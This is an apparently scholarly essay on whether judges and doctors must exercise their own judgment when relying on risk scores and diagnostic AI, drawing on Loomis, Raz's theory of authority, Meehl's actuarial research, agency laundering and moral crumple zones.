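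Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, responds to Richard and Daniel Susskind's claim in *The Future of the Professions* that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome". She thinks that may be true of what climbers need from a mountain guide, even though their lives depend on him. But people often turn to lawyers and doctors when something threatens their sense of who they are, such as a murder charge, a divorce or a grave illness. A lawyer who treats an accused man as a file, or as a child, can make that threat worse even if she wins his case. For Delacroix, the issue is moral equality, the idea that people have equal worth whatever their status.

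She adds that legal problems often require uncomfortable value judgments, so lawyers will be tempted to "pass the moral buck" to a system whose answers seem certain. She believes any system that lets professionals relax about the ethics of a case will weaken the attention their responsibility requires.

Neither argument rules out deference on purely technical matters. A doctor could let software measure a tumour and spend the time she saves asking the patient what he hopes treatment will achieve. Delacroix sees little harm in automating parking fines. But Pasquale doubts that anyone can identify in advance which routine appointments will involve a decision that depends on the patient's values. If he is right, the doctor has to be attentive enough in all of them to notice such a decision.

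### Agency laundering

Some people use a tool so that they don't have to give reasons. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, after money laundering, in which criminals mix dirty money with the income of an honest business.

In one example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a field of study. She has the power to do it but does not want to face the anger of the people who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will abolish the field, then tells her colleagues that the committee decided. In a second version, she can also predict the vote, but she appoints the committee because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. She launders nothing in this version, because she only has to explain her choice to let a committee decide, and she can do so honestly.

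On their definition, a person launders her agency when:

1. she is morally responsible for some matter;
2. she ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it;
3. she openly or implicitly credits that other thing with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. by doing so, she obscures how far she herself caused what happened;
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

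They cite a real case from Houston, where the school district rated teachers with a private company's statistical model, which drew on pupils' test results, and used the ratings to dismiss teachers. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that is different from how much a particular teacher contributed to it. The district therefore gave the teachers it dismissed a faulty explanation for their dismissal.

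Rubel and colleagues conclude that the Loomis sentence was not laundering under their definition. Judge Horne plausibly met the first three conditions, since by using the score he implied that it was reliable and fair. But he also gave his own reasons, as the Loomis rule requires, and a judge who does that cannot pass responsibility to the tool.

In an earlier article, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine a harder case, in which a judge deliberates properly but writes only that he agrees with the COMPAS report. He has laundered his agency, even though he has breached no other duty, because the defendant cannot find out what the judge himself thought. But he has not rubber-stamped the report, because he deliberated. An official can also rubber-stamp without laundering, if he openly admits that he signs whatever the software recommends.

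The definition also doesn't cover a failure that matters more now that software can draft a judge's reasons. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that Horne may have been confabulating, giving his own reasons for a result that came from the score. They say this still would not be laundering, because he would have obscured the tool's part in the sentence rather than his own. That follows from their definition, but Loomis would still have received a false account. The Loomis rule protects defendants fairly well from judges who use a tool to obscure their own responsibility, but it protects them poorly when a judge conceals the tool's influence.

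### Doctors who follow protocols

A doctor treating a suspected stroke may follow her hospital's protocol without working out for herself why each step is there. Most people would call that good medicine. If the strict view condemned it, that would count heavily against the view.

Its defenders can reply that she does have reasons of her own. She had to examine the patient to find that he has the condition the protocol covers and that nothing about him makes it unsuitable. Pasquale uses the history of clinical guidelines to show how much judgment they leave to doctors. Physicians' groups began writing guidelines for common conditions in the 1960s, and there are now at least five for congestive heart failure. After lawyers started citing guidelines in malpractice suits, doctors who usually worked for the defence wrote ones that accepted a very wide range of treatment, while those who usually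 worked for plaintiffs wrote stricter ones. Somebody still has to choose between guidelines and notice when one does not fit the patient.

But a doctor who follows an AI recommendation can make much the same defence. She can point out that her patient resembles the people the developers tested the tool on, and that she looked for anything unusual and found nothing. The best remaining difference is that a protocol usually states its conditions. If it tells her to withhold a clot-dissolving drug after recent surgery, she can see that the danger is bleeding and apply the same reasoning to a patient with a recent injury, even if the protocol does not mention injuries. An opaque recommendation states no such condition, so she cannot tell which facts about her patient would undermine it.

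Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, doubts that this difference makes it wrong to follow opaque advice. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands what justifies the guidance, from mere conformity, in which she only follows it. A child who keeps away from a hot stove only because his parents told him to is merely conforming, but he still avoids the burn. Adults do this constantly. Patients follow medical advice they could not assess without years of training, and courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and argues that it lets people accomplish more than they could alone. He assumes for the sake of argument that the opaque process behind the advice works, and thinks only its results can show whether it does.

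A defender of the strict view can accept most of this. A patient can reasonably follow advice he does not understand, partly because his doctor understands it. But if the doctor is merely following the software, and its developers cannot explain its output either, nobody involved knows the reasons for the advice. Ferreira concedes that some algorithms allow no exchange of reasons, but he does not think this disqualifies their guidance. The disagreement is over whether somebody has to understand each decision. Ferreira's case is persuasive for people who follow advice about their own lives, but it is weaker for a judge, because somebody else bears the consequences of her conformity.

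### Reasons about the case and reasons about the tool

Suppose the bail judge tells the man, "I have studied this tool. Most people who score eight miss court or commit another offence, so I detain people who score eight." She has given a reason that she sincerely holds and could defend under questioning. Defenders of the strict view need to explain why it is not enough.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions two reasons for wanting individual decisions. The first is that a judge may have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, and would waste it by ignoring the file. This reason would weaken as developers gave their tools more information. The second reason is moral. People may regard a human decision about an individual as more legitimate than one that follows a rule, and greater accuracy would not necessarily change their minds.

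An objector can reply that reasons about individuals also rest on generalisations. The man's two missed court dates matter only because people who have missed court before are more likely to miss it again. If a judge may jail him on that rough generalisation, it is hard to see why she may not use a more accurate one based on thousands of records.

The best answer is that he can contest the missed dates, for instance by showing that the court sent the notice to an old address. If the only reason is a secret score, he can, like Loomis, correct the facts behind it but not dispute their weight. This is a good answer, but it limits the strict view, because it is an objection to secret or unintelligible tools and would mostly not apply to a simple points system that the court published in full.

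Rubel and colleagues approach the problem differently by imagining an agency that adopts a risk tool to correct its staff's arbitrary assessments and openly acknowledges the tool's biases. Like the head of department who believes in democracy, the agency has to account for its decision to use the tool, and it has hidden nothing. The tool's record is the right kind of reason for that decision.

A sentencing judge is in a different position because the law makes it her job to decide what should happen to this defendant, not to choose a system to decide for everyone. The tool's track record can justify giving its score some weight, but she still needs reasons about the defendant to show that she has done that job. Justice Abrahamson's proposal in Loomis, that judges evaluate the tool on the record, would have added to those reasons without replacing them.

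Doctors can rely more on a tool's track record than judges can. Some software detects weak hearts from signs in a heart tracing that no cardiologist can see, so its track record is the doctor's only reason to believe a result. She can tell the patient this, check whether anything about him makes the result doubtful, and let him decide about further tests. A defendant cannot refuse his sentence or get a second opinion, so he depends more on the judge's reasons to protect him.

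### Correct decisions that nobody examined

Suppose the judge orders the man's detention without opening his file, and any careful judge who read it would have detained him too. She has done her job badly, but it is less clear that she has wronged him.

If she owed him reasons and had none, she wronged him, whatever the file contained. On the argument from the professional relationship, a doctor likewise wrongs a patient she never considered as a person. On the safeguard argument, she exposed him to the risk of an error that nobody would catch, and was only lucky that there was none. If her fault was giving away authority she had no right to give away, she mainly wronged the legislature that gave it to her. Rubel and colleagues say something similar about laundering. The head of department who hides behind her committee wrongs her colleagues even if the field deserved to go.

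A sceptic will ask what the man has lost, since he would be in jail either way. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar question in Carey v. Piphus (1978), in which two Chicago students sued after their schools suspended them without proper hearings. The Court held that they could recover damages even if they had deserved their suspensions, but no more than one dollar each unless they could prove that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them. Defenders of the strict view can accept both parts of that ruling, and say that an unexamined decision wrongs the person it affects even when it is correct, but that the wrong may be small if it does no further harm.

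That is consistent with the FSMB's view that a good outcome does not excuse thoughtless agreement. But the concession limits what the strict view can justify. If the wrong in each correct but unexamined decision is small, avoiding it cannot justify many more incorrect decisions, or leaving many people with no help. The Susskinds make this point about access, and Delacroix quotes them as calling some loss in the moral character of professional work "a price worth paying" for expertise that more people can afford.

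Delacroix replies that this burden is avoidable if designers build systems that keep professionals engaged. She favours software that regularly asks for their input and lets them monitor what it learns from them. That may be the right aim for designers, but it does not help a judge with a hundred hearings this morning and software her court has already bought. If she cannot examine every file, she can read those where a mistake would do the most damage and state on the record that she relied on the score in the others. On the strict view she would still be in breach in those other cases, but she would not be laundering her agency, and each defendant would know what to challenge.

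## The view that following a more accurate tool can satisfy the duty or be required by it

On the strict view, a judge with a hundred hearings breaches her duty whenever she relies on the score without reading the file, however accurate the tool is. Two claims contradict this view, one that following a more accurate tool can satisfy the duty and the other that the duty can require following it. People often confuse the two claims because both start from the fact that some tools predict better than the professionals who use them.

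The moderate claim is that a professional can exercise her judgment once, when she decides that a tool deserves deference on a certain kind of question, and need not do so again in every case. A radiologist who has studied how well a program finds fractures, and has checked that her patients resemble those in its trials, may then accept its answers. The strong claim is that she must accept them. If the program is more accurate than she is, overriding it will harm patients on average, so she owes it to them not to. A judge would owe the same to the public.

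The moderate claim is that a doctor can satisfy the duty by deferring to a more accurate tool, and the strong claim is that a doctor who doesn't defer violates it. Evidence that the tool is accurate supports both claims, but the strong one requires much more support.

### Raz on authority

The moderate claim can draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer was that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if she is more likely to do what the reasons she already has require by following its directives than by working out for herself what to do.

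Raz's pre-emption thesis concerns what a person should do with a directive once she has it. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. Raz writes, in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, that the arbitrator's decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others". It replaces the reasons on which it depends. The arbitrator has already weighed those reasons, so a party who weighs them again alongside the decision counts them twice.

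For the radiologist, the reasons are her patient's need for the right treatment and the signs on the X-ray that bear on it. If the program finds fractures more reliably than she does, she will treat more patients correctly by following it. Under pre-emption, she also shouldn't weigh the program's finding of a fracture against her own impression that a faint line is only a shadow. The program has already taken the line into account, and it is better than she is at telling fractures from shadows.

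Raz's view is nearly the opposite of the advice in Loomis, which lets a judge treat the score as one factor among others. A judge who adds a COMPAS score to the criminal record it is partly based on counts that record twice, which Raz warned against.

Raz did not ask for blind obedience. He compared checking an authority to checking a sum of thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see the total is wrong without adding the numbers again. But a total that is off by thousands may look right. Likewise, the radiologist can reject a mark that falls on the label at the edge of the film and still defer on every mark she could check only by reading the whole image herself.

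A program isn't an authority in Raz's full sense, since it has no right to anyone's obedience. Himma's title expresses a familiar complaint about Raz's theory, that knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to give orders. The complaint matters less here because the radiologist is trusting the program about a fact, not obeying it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from orders to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

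Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani interprets this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises the condition as part of a general theory of authority. The condition seems right for professionals, though, and it keeps the moderate claim from excusing rubber-stamping. A doctor who adopts a program because the hospital bought it has no reliable belief about its accuracy, even if the program is excellent. Judge Horne could not have met the condition in Loomis, given the secrecy around COMPAS and the lack of a Wisconsin study.

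### Clinical and actuarial judgment

Psychologists have long asked whether tools predict better than professionals. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book comparing two ways of making predictions from the same facts. In the clinical method a person combines the facts in her head, while in the actuarial method a formula derived from past cases combines them and nobody adjusts the answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would reoffend on parole or recover from a mental illness. In every study the formula did at least as well as the professionals, although many of the formulas were crude.

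Later research mostly supported his conclusion. In a 1996 preface excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies went against the general result. The full analysis of those studies, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, was slightly more favorable to professionals. They did substantially better in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of counting. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47%, and the rest were close to ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

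The ties matter for the strong claim because a doctor who overrides a formula that is no better than she is may be wasting her time, but she does not seem to wrong her patient.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl summarised the research for a wider audience in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They gave several reasons for the formulas' success. A formula always gives the same result from the same facts, whereas people's answers vary with tiredness, recent experience and the order in which they see the facts. Professionals also seldom learn how their predictions turned out. A psychologist who tells a court that a man is dangerous may never hear of him again, so she gets little chance to improve.

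One study they described bears directly on overrides. Clinicians used intelligence test results to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disorder. A decision rule got 83% of new cases right, while inexperienced clinicians got 63% and experienced ones 58%. When the researchers showed them the rule's answers, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, though both groups would have done better by copying the rule. The more the clinicians relied on it, the more they improved.

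These studies compared people and formulas on the same data, usually test scores or coded answers. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out anything a doctor might learn by talking to the patient. More recent comparisons have a similar weakness. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85% accuracy on difficult written cases, while experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that. The physicians in that test had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines they can use when treating patients.

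Berz also cites a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups of AI models beat 85% of doctors, but mixed groups of doctors and models beat either alone because doctors and models made different mistakes. This is good evidence that human opinions still improve accuracy. It doesn't show that one doctor should make the final decision, since the mixed groups pooled their answers and gave no member a veto.

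### When overriding pays

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor follows it in 950 of those cases and overrides it in 50. Since there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects a mistake by the tool or introduces a new one.

If 30 of her overrides are right, she corrects 30 mistakes and introduces 20, and the total rises from 900 to 910. If only 15 are right, she corrects 15 and introduces 35, and it falls to 880. In general, if r of the 50 overrides are right, the number of correct cases is

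900 + r − (50 − r) = 850 + 2r.

This exceeds 900 only when r is more than 25. Overriding therefore pays only when more than half the overrides are right.

This test is hard to pass because the tool is right nine times in ten. If the doctor chose her 50 cases at random, about five of her overrides would be right, and the total would fall to 860. To improve on the tool, she has to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, over five times its usual error rate.

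A doctor can improve on the tool's results by overriding it selectively, even if she is less accurate overall. If she would get 850 of the 1,000 cases right by herself and disagrees with the tool in 150, the tool's lead of 50 must come from those disagreements, because in the other 850 cases they are right or wrong together. The tool must therefore be right in 100 of the disagreements and she in 50. On any yes-or-no question, whichever of the two is more accurate overall is right in most of their disagreements, so a less accurate doctor who overrides the tool every time she disagrees will make things worse. She can still help if she overrides it in only a third of the disagreements and is right in most of that third.

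Raz's argument for pre-emption has the same structure. Somebody who follows a better authority only when she agrees with it gets no benefit from it, because she would have done the same thing anyway. The argument allows exceptions if she can identify a class of cases in which she does better than the authority.

The threshold of one half also applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor who overrides the tool's "no cancer" results does good on balance if more than one in eleven of those overrides is right. For her overrides of "cancer" results to do good on balance, more than ten in eleven must be right. A hospital that counts overrides without separating these two kinds could criticise a doctor for sensible caution.

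The tool's designers may already have taken these harms into account by making it flag doubtful scans. In that case, a doctor who also leans towards caution counts them twice, and many of her extra biopsies will be unnecessary.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a person sometimes has a decisive fact that the formula doesn't include. In a later version of his example, a formula with an excellent record gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a cast should ignore the formula.

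A broken leg makes a good exception because it is easy to verify, its effect on plans for an evening out is obvious, and it is rare enough that the formula's designers had little or no data on it. A medical equivalent would be a program that recommends a blood thinner for a man who fell and hit his head an hour ago. If the program's records don't include the fall, the doctor should hold off on the drug until she knows whether he is bleeding.

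Such cases are consistent with pre-emption. A directive replaces only the reasons it depends on, and the program's recommendation didn't depend on the fall. A doctor who defers to a tool but stays alert for broken legs resembles the officials in British Oxygen, who could follow a precise policy as long as they stayed open to exceptions.

Professionals see broken-leg cases too readily. A bail judge may think a defendant's sincere apology makes him an exception, although some people who apologize sincerely still miss their next hearing. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They suspected that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might beat it, but said nobody had tested this properly. Field data are needed to show whether overrides help in real courts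 and hospitals.

Opaque tools make exceptions harder to identify. Meehl could read his formula and see that it contained nothing about legs. A doctor whose program takes the entire medical record as input may not know whether it gave weight to the nurse's note about the fall. If it did, and she overrides its recommendation because of the fall, she may be counting the fall twice. Developers could help a great deal by listing the facts that affect a tool's recommendations, even if they can't explain how the tool combines them.

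### From accuracy to obligation

Meehl went beyond the moderate claim. In a 1986 essay looking back on his book, he argued that it is unethical to forecast something important about a student, a criminal or a patient by the less accurate method, particularly when that method costs more. He called the warmer feel of a psychologist's own judgment "a shabby excuse" for preferring it.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation, both epistemic and professional, to align their medical verdicts with the systems'. The epistemic part concerns what a doctor should believe, and the professional part concerns what she owes her patients. "Prima facie" means that other considerations can outweigh the obligation.

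Bjerring and Busch then argue that acting on the duty to follow the better system would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. A doctor can't share the reasons behind a verdict if she doesn't have them. Their argument is therefore awkward support for the strong claim, because they think the duty is real but that fulfilling it will harm something valuable.

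Malpractice law could create a similar duty. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), predicted that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, American law will make it the standard of care in some specialties. Hospitals that still relied on human diagnosticians would then face negligence claims when things went wrong. A doctor who overrode the machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", because a jury would hear that the machine was more likely to be right.

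But Froomkin and colleagues wanted to change the course they thought the law was taking. They feared a diagnostic monoculture, in which a whole specialty depends on one mechanised approach. Fewer doctors would learn to diagnose, although developers need doctors' diagnoses to train better systems. The databases would fill up with the machine's conclusions and the results of treatments based on them. If the machine consistently misread some set of symptoms, the data might contain no evidence of a better reading. They proposed that the standard of care require a doctor's meaningful participation, and conceded that this would be expensive.

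### A duty to use AI in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed part of this question in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which concludes that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. The Taskforce clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

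Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* says the test for negligence is whether a reasonable professional of similar seniority or expertise ought to have used AI for the work in question. Professional guidance and expert evidence about what competent colleagues do will help to settle that. A solicitor might fail this test by never advising a client in heavy commercial litigation to consider AI for reviewing a mass of documents, and a radiologist might fail it by not using a system that is effective at finding tumours.

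Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) relates the second example to the ordinary English test of medical negligence. Under Bolam (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Bolitho (1997) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. So a radiologist who works without the software isn't negligent as long as some responsible radiologists do the same and can give a sensible reason for it. She would risk being found negligent if habit were the only reason left.

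None of this amounts to a duty to follow the software. The taskforce treats AI as a tool like any other, and says that a professional who fails to oversee its outputs is likely to be negligent too. A radiologist could run the program, re-examine the spot it marked, decide that the spot is harmless and still comply fully with the statement. Under the strong claim, however, she would have breached her duty if the program assessed such spots more accurately than she did.

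The statement doesn't bind any court, though Mills & Reeve, another law firm, expects it to influence judges. Vos wrote in his foreword that few cases in this area have reached the courts. In Minnesota Lawyer's *Experts foresee legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026), one expert, Lamoureux, says American clients haven't yet sued lawyers for failing to use AI because they would have to prove that a particular tool, given a particular prompt at the right moment, would have changed the result. The economist Anton Korinek says in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that AI is on its way to becoming part of the standard of care in medicine but is "not quite there yet", because professionals have not agreed that using it is best practice.

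Proving causation is much easier against a doctor who overrode the tool than against one who never used it, because the patient's record shows what the tool recommended and nobody has to guess. If it recommended a biopsy, the doctor decided against one and the patient turned out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer already has most of the argument. Until the standard of care clearly requires the tool, the law may therefore put more pressure on doctors who consult it and think for themselves than on doctors who ignore it.

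### When a doctor would have to follow

Berz gives the most careful recent account of when English law could require a doctor to follow a tool. In her view doctors have no general duty to do so at present, and better average accuracy can't create one by itself. Three conditions have to hold before a duty can arise:

- the tool has regulatory approval, and using it for this patient is lawful and clinically appropriate;
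- a body with the expertise to evaluate it has endorsed it, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for England;
- the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this output.

Even then, the doctor may depart from the recommendation if she can justify doing so, for instance by showing that the tool's training data did not cover patients like hers, but unease alone would not be enough. Berz would also hold a doctor negligent in some cases for following an endorsed tool, such as when its output contradicts the other clinical evidence and she orders no further tests.

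One of Berz's arguments against relying on averages is that a tool that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor. That is true, and a leading specialist may be right to override a program that a trainee should follow. But few doctors have an accurate record of their own mistakes, and many would wrongly count themselves among the exceptions. As the arithmetic above shows, even a doctor less accurate than the tool can improve on it if she picks her overrides well, so a court would do better to ask why she overrode the tool in this case than how accurate she is in general.

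Her demand for an intelligible output is more doubtful. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown that they did. Berz answers that drug trials meet clear standards of safety and efficacy, whereas the standards for testing AI are underdeveloped. That is a good reason for caution now, but it is an objection to the quality of the testing. If regulators tested diagnostic programs as thoroughly as drugs, it would be hard to defend a doctor who rejected a proven program only because its output could not be explained.

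### What a track record covers

A tool's accuracy record covers only the cases on which it was tested. Berz cites tests in which machine-learning models of a kind widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She attributes such failures largely to training the models on past records without incorporating knowledge of physiology, which makes them perform poorly on unusual patients.

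High overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on one kind of case. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example involve a rare condition, and the tool is right about only 20 of them. If it is right about 880 of the other 950, its overall accuracy is still 90%. A doctor who decided those 50 cases herself and got only 30 right would raise the total number of correct decisions from 900 to 910. Someone who knew only the tool's overall accuracy would probably tell her to follow it in those cases too.

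This limits the moderate claim but doesn't refute it. The single decision to defer must be about a specific tool, question and population, and the professional must make it again when any of them changes. A hospital that updates its software, or starts receiving patients from a different area, can't rely on its earlier assessment.

### Questions that a forecast leaves open

Accepting a tool's forecast doesn't justify following its recommendation. Suppose a bail tool with a sound record shows that 40% of defendants who score eight miss a court date. The judge has good reason to accept that figure. But a recommendation to detain a defendant with that score also assumes that a 40% risk is high enough to jail someone who hasn't been convicted, and data on missed hearings can't establish that. Whoever chose the cut-off made that judgment, and a judge who follows the recommendation adopts it.

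The problem is sharper in sentencing, because a sentence has aims that a forecast of reoffending does not address, such as giving an offender the punishment he deserves. By Raz's own standard, the tool would have to help the judge comply with all the reasons that apply to her, and COMPAS bears on only some of them. It is also impossible to measure how often a tool picks the right sentence, since judges have no agreed answers to check it against.

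In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz added a condition that strengthens this objection. Following an authority is justified only on matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Reading an X-ray is plainly such a matter, and choosing a spouse plainly isn't, even if an agency could choose better. Criminal sentencing differs from both because the public, not the judge, has an interest in the judge making the decision.

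An objection to Raz from democratic theory helps explain that interest. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that his normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A judge likewise holds her power because the public gave it to her through a process it accepts, and she would not lose it to a neighbour who made better predictions. A tool's greater accuracy gives her a reason to believe its forecasts, but it does not give the tool her authority. If she follows its recommendations when no law requires her to, she is making that rule herself.

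The same division exists in medicine. A program may estimate better than any doctor how much a blood thinner would lower a man's risk of stroke and raise his risk of bleeding, but whether to accept one risk to reduce the other is largely his decision. The duty that Bjerring and Busch describe is most plausible when applied to the estimates. A duty to rely on those does not require the doctor to adopt the program's treatment recommendation, and if she doesn't, there is less conflict with patient-centred care.

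### Noticing when the tool fails

Someone has to notice when a tool stops being accurate, and a doctor who always defers to it is badly placed to do so. Some diagnoses can be checked by a later test, such as a biopsy for cancer, whose result doesn't depend on what the program said. Others can be checked only against another opinion, and if every doctor has adopted the program's opinion, its record will look perfect even when it is wrong.

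The interests of current and later patients can conflict here. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledged that keeping human judgment involved benefits society, but the current patient wants whichever diagnosis is more likely to be right. A doctor who overrides a better tool to keep her skills sharp puts that patient at greater risk of misdiagnosis for the benefit of later ones.

She can keep watch without doing that. In a sample of cases, she could record her own diagnosis and then follow the tool unless she knows of something like a broken leg. The hospital would investigate the disagreements and could learn that the tool was failing on some group of patients before many of them were harmed. A doctor working this way would satisfy the moderate claim and nearly all of the strong one. On the strict view, she would still breach the duty whenever she followed the tool against her own diagnosis and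 could give no reason except its track record.

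## The view that the duty blames individuals for failures of institutions

A doctor who monitors a tool by recording her own diagnoses needs time, and her hospital decides how much she has. The bail judge depends on her court in the same way. She did not buy the risk tool, test it on local defendants or schedule forty hearings for one morning. If she signs an order without thinking and jails a harmless man, the question under both the strict view and its rivals is whether she breached her duty. Some critics reply that this question mainly helps the people who put her in that position.

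Critics of the duty argue that it is unfair to professionals, who take the blame for results they could barely influence. They also argue that it fails defendants and patients, because the promise of human judgment lets an institution adopt a tool that it would otherwise have to fix or reject. The second complaint is more serious, since blaming a judge unfairly is less bad than detaining someone wrongfully.

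### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures over which they had little control. Elish called such an operator a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology at the operator's expense.

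One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

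American regulators certify an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. When the handover goes badly, therefore, only the pilot can officially have failed. A federal rule also makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority over it. Medical boards similarly hold doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI. If a program marks the wrong spot on a scan and the doctor accepts it, the program has still done what its maker promised, because the maker promised only a suggestion.

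Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the woman, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

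Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had traced it to the software before the press took an interest. An operator is more likely to be blamed unfairly if she seems to have had a chance to prevent the accident. Judges and doctors usually seem to have had that chance, because the file was in front of them.

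The comparison with pilots has limits. A doctor usually has more than the four minutes those pilots had, and American judges are almost entirely immune from damages claims over their rulings, though many must face voters. Elish accepts that operators' mistakes contributed to the accidents she describes, so although her cases show that other people deserved much of the blame, the operators may still have deserved some.

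### Oversight as cover for weak tools

Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies that built the system had far more say than any detective over whether the city used it.

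Green (2021) uses this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* to show how institutions can take credit for a tool's successes and blame their staff for its failures. Austria's employment service did something similar with an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion that a person would review.

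Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded from research on automation bias and overrides that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies assume. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can deflect objections to a biased or inaccurate tool, without improving it, by replying that a person makes the final decision.

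He makes the same criticism of Loomis. He thinks the Wisconsin Supreme Court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to show to judges, instead of trusting them to allow for its flaws. He also accuses the court of wanting scores to improve sentences without changing any. That is a little unfair, since the majority let judges weigh a score as one factor among others. But his main criticism is sound, because the court left trial judges to allow for flaws that the justices had not managed to assess.

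Green also finds it odd that an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. He calls this "an impossible task", a phrase from research on automation. That is too strong, because a doctor who is less accurate than a program can still improve on it if she chooses her overrides well. But an agency that relies on its staff to do this ought to have some evidence that they can.

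*Strange Loops* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, distinguishes human control over a decision from the appearance of it. The paper calls the mere appearance "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. This appearance can mislead the public as well as the person affected. A defendant who thinks a judge weighed his case may never think to challenge the software, and voters who believe that officials make the decisions have little reason to demand rules for the software.

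A person who really is involved may still have no clear job. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm is inflexible, add a flexible human, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. It may instead combine a machine's rigidity with a person's slowness and bias. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the process down and being accountable for the result. A law that only requires human involvement doesn't specify which role the person should fill. A person can take the blame just by signing, without the time, training and access to evidence needed to correct errors.

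### How fear of blame changes decisions

Blame can make professionals defer to an algorithm, which weakens the argument that blaming them might be worth the unfairness if it made them more careful. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi expect other people to view departures from an algorithm with suspicion and demand extensive justification, so that a professional needs courage as well as a good reason to depart from it.

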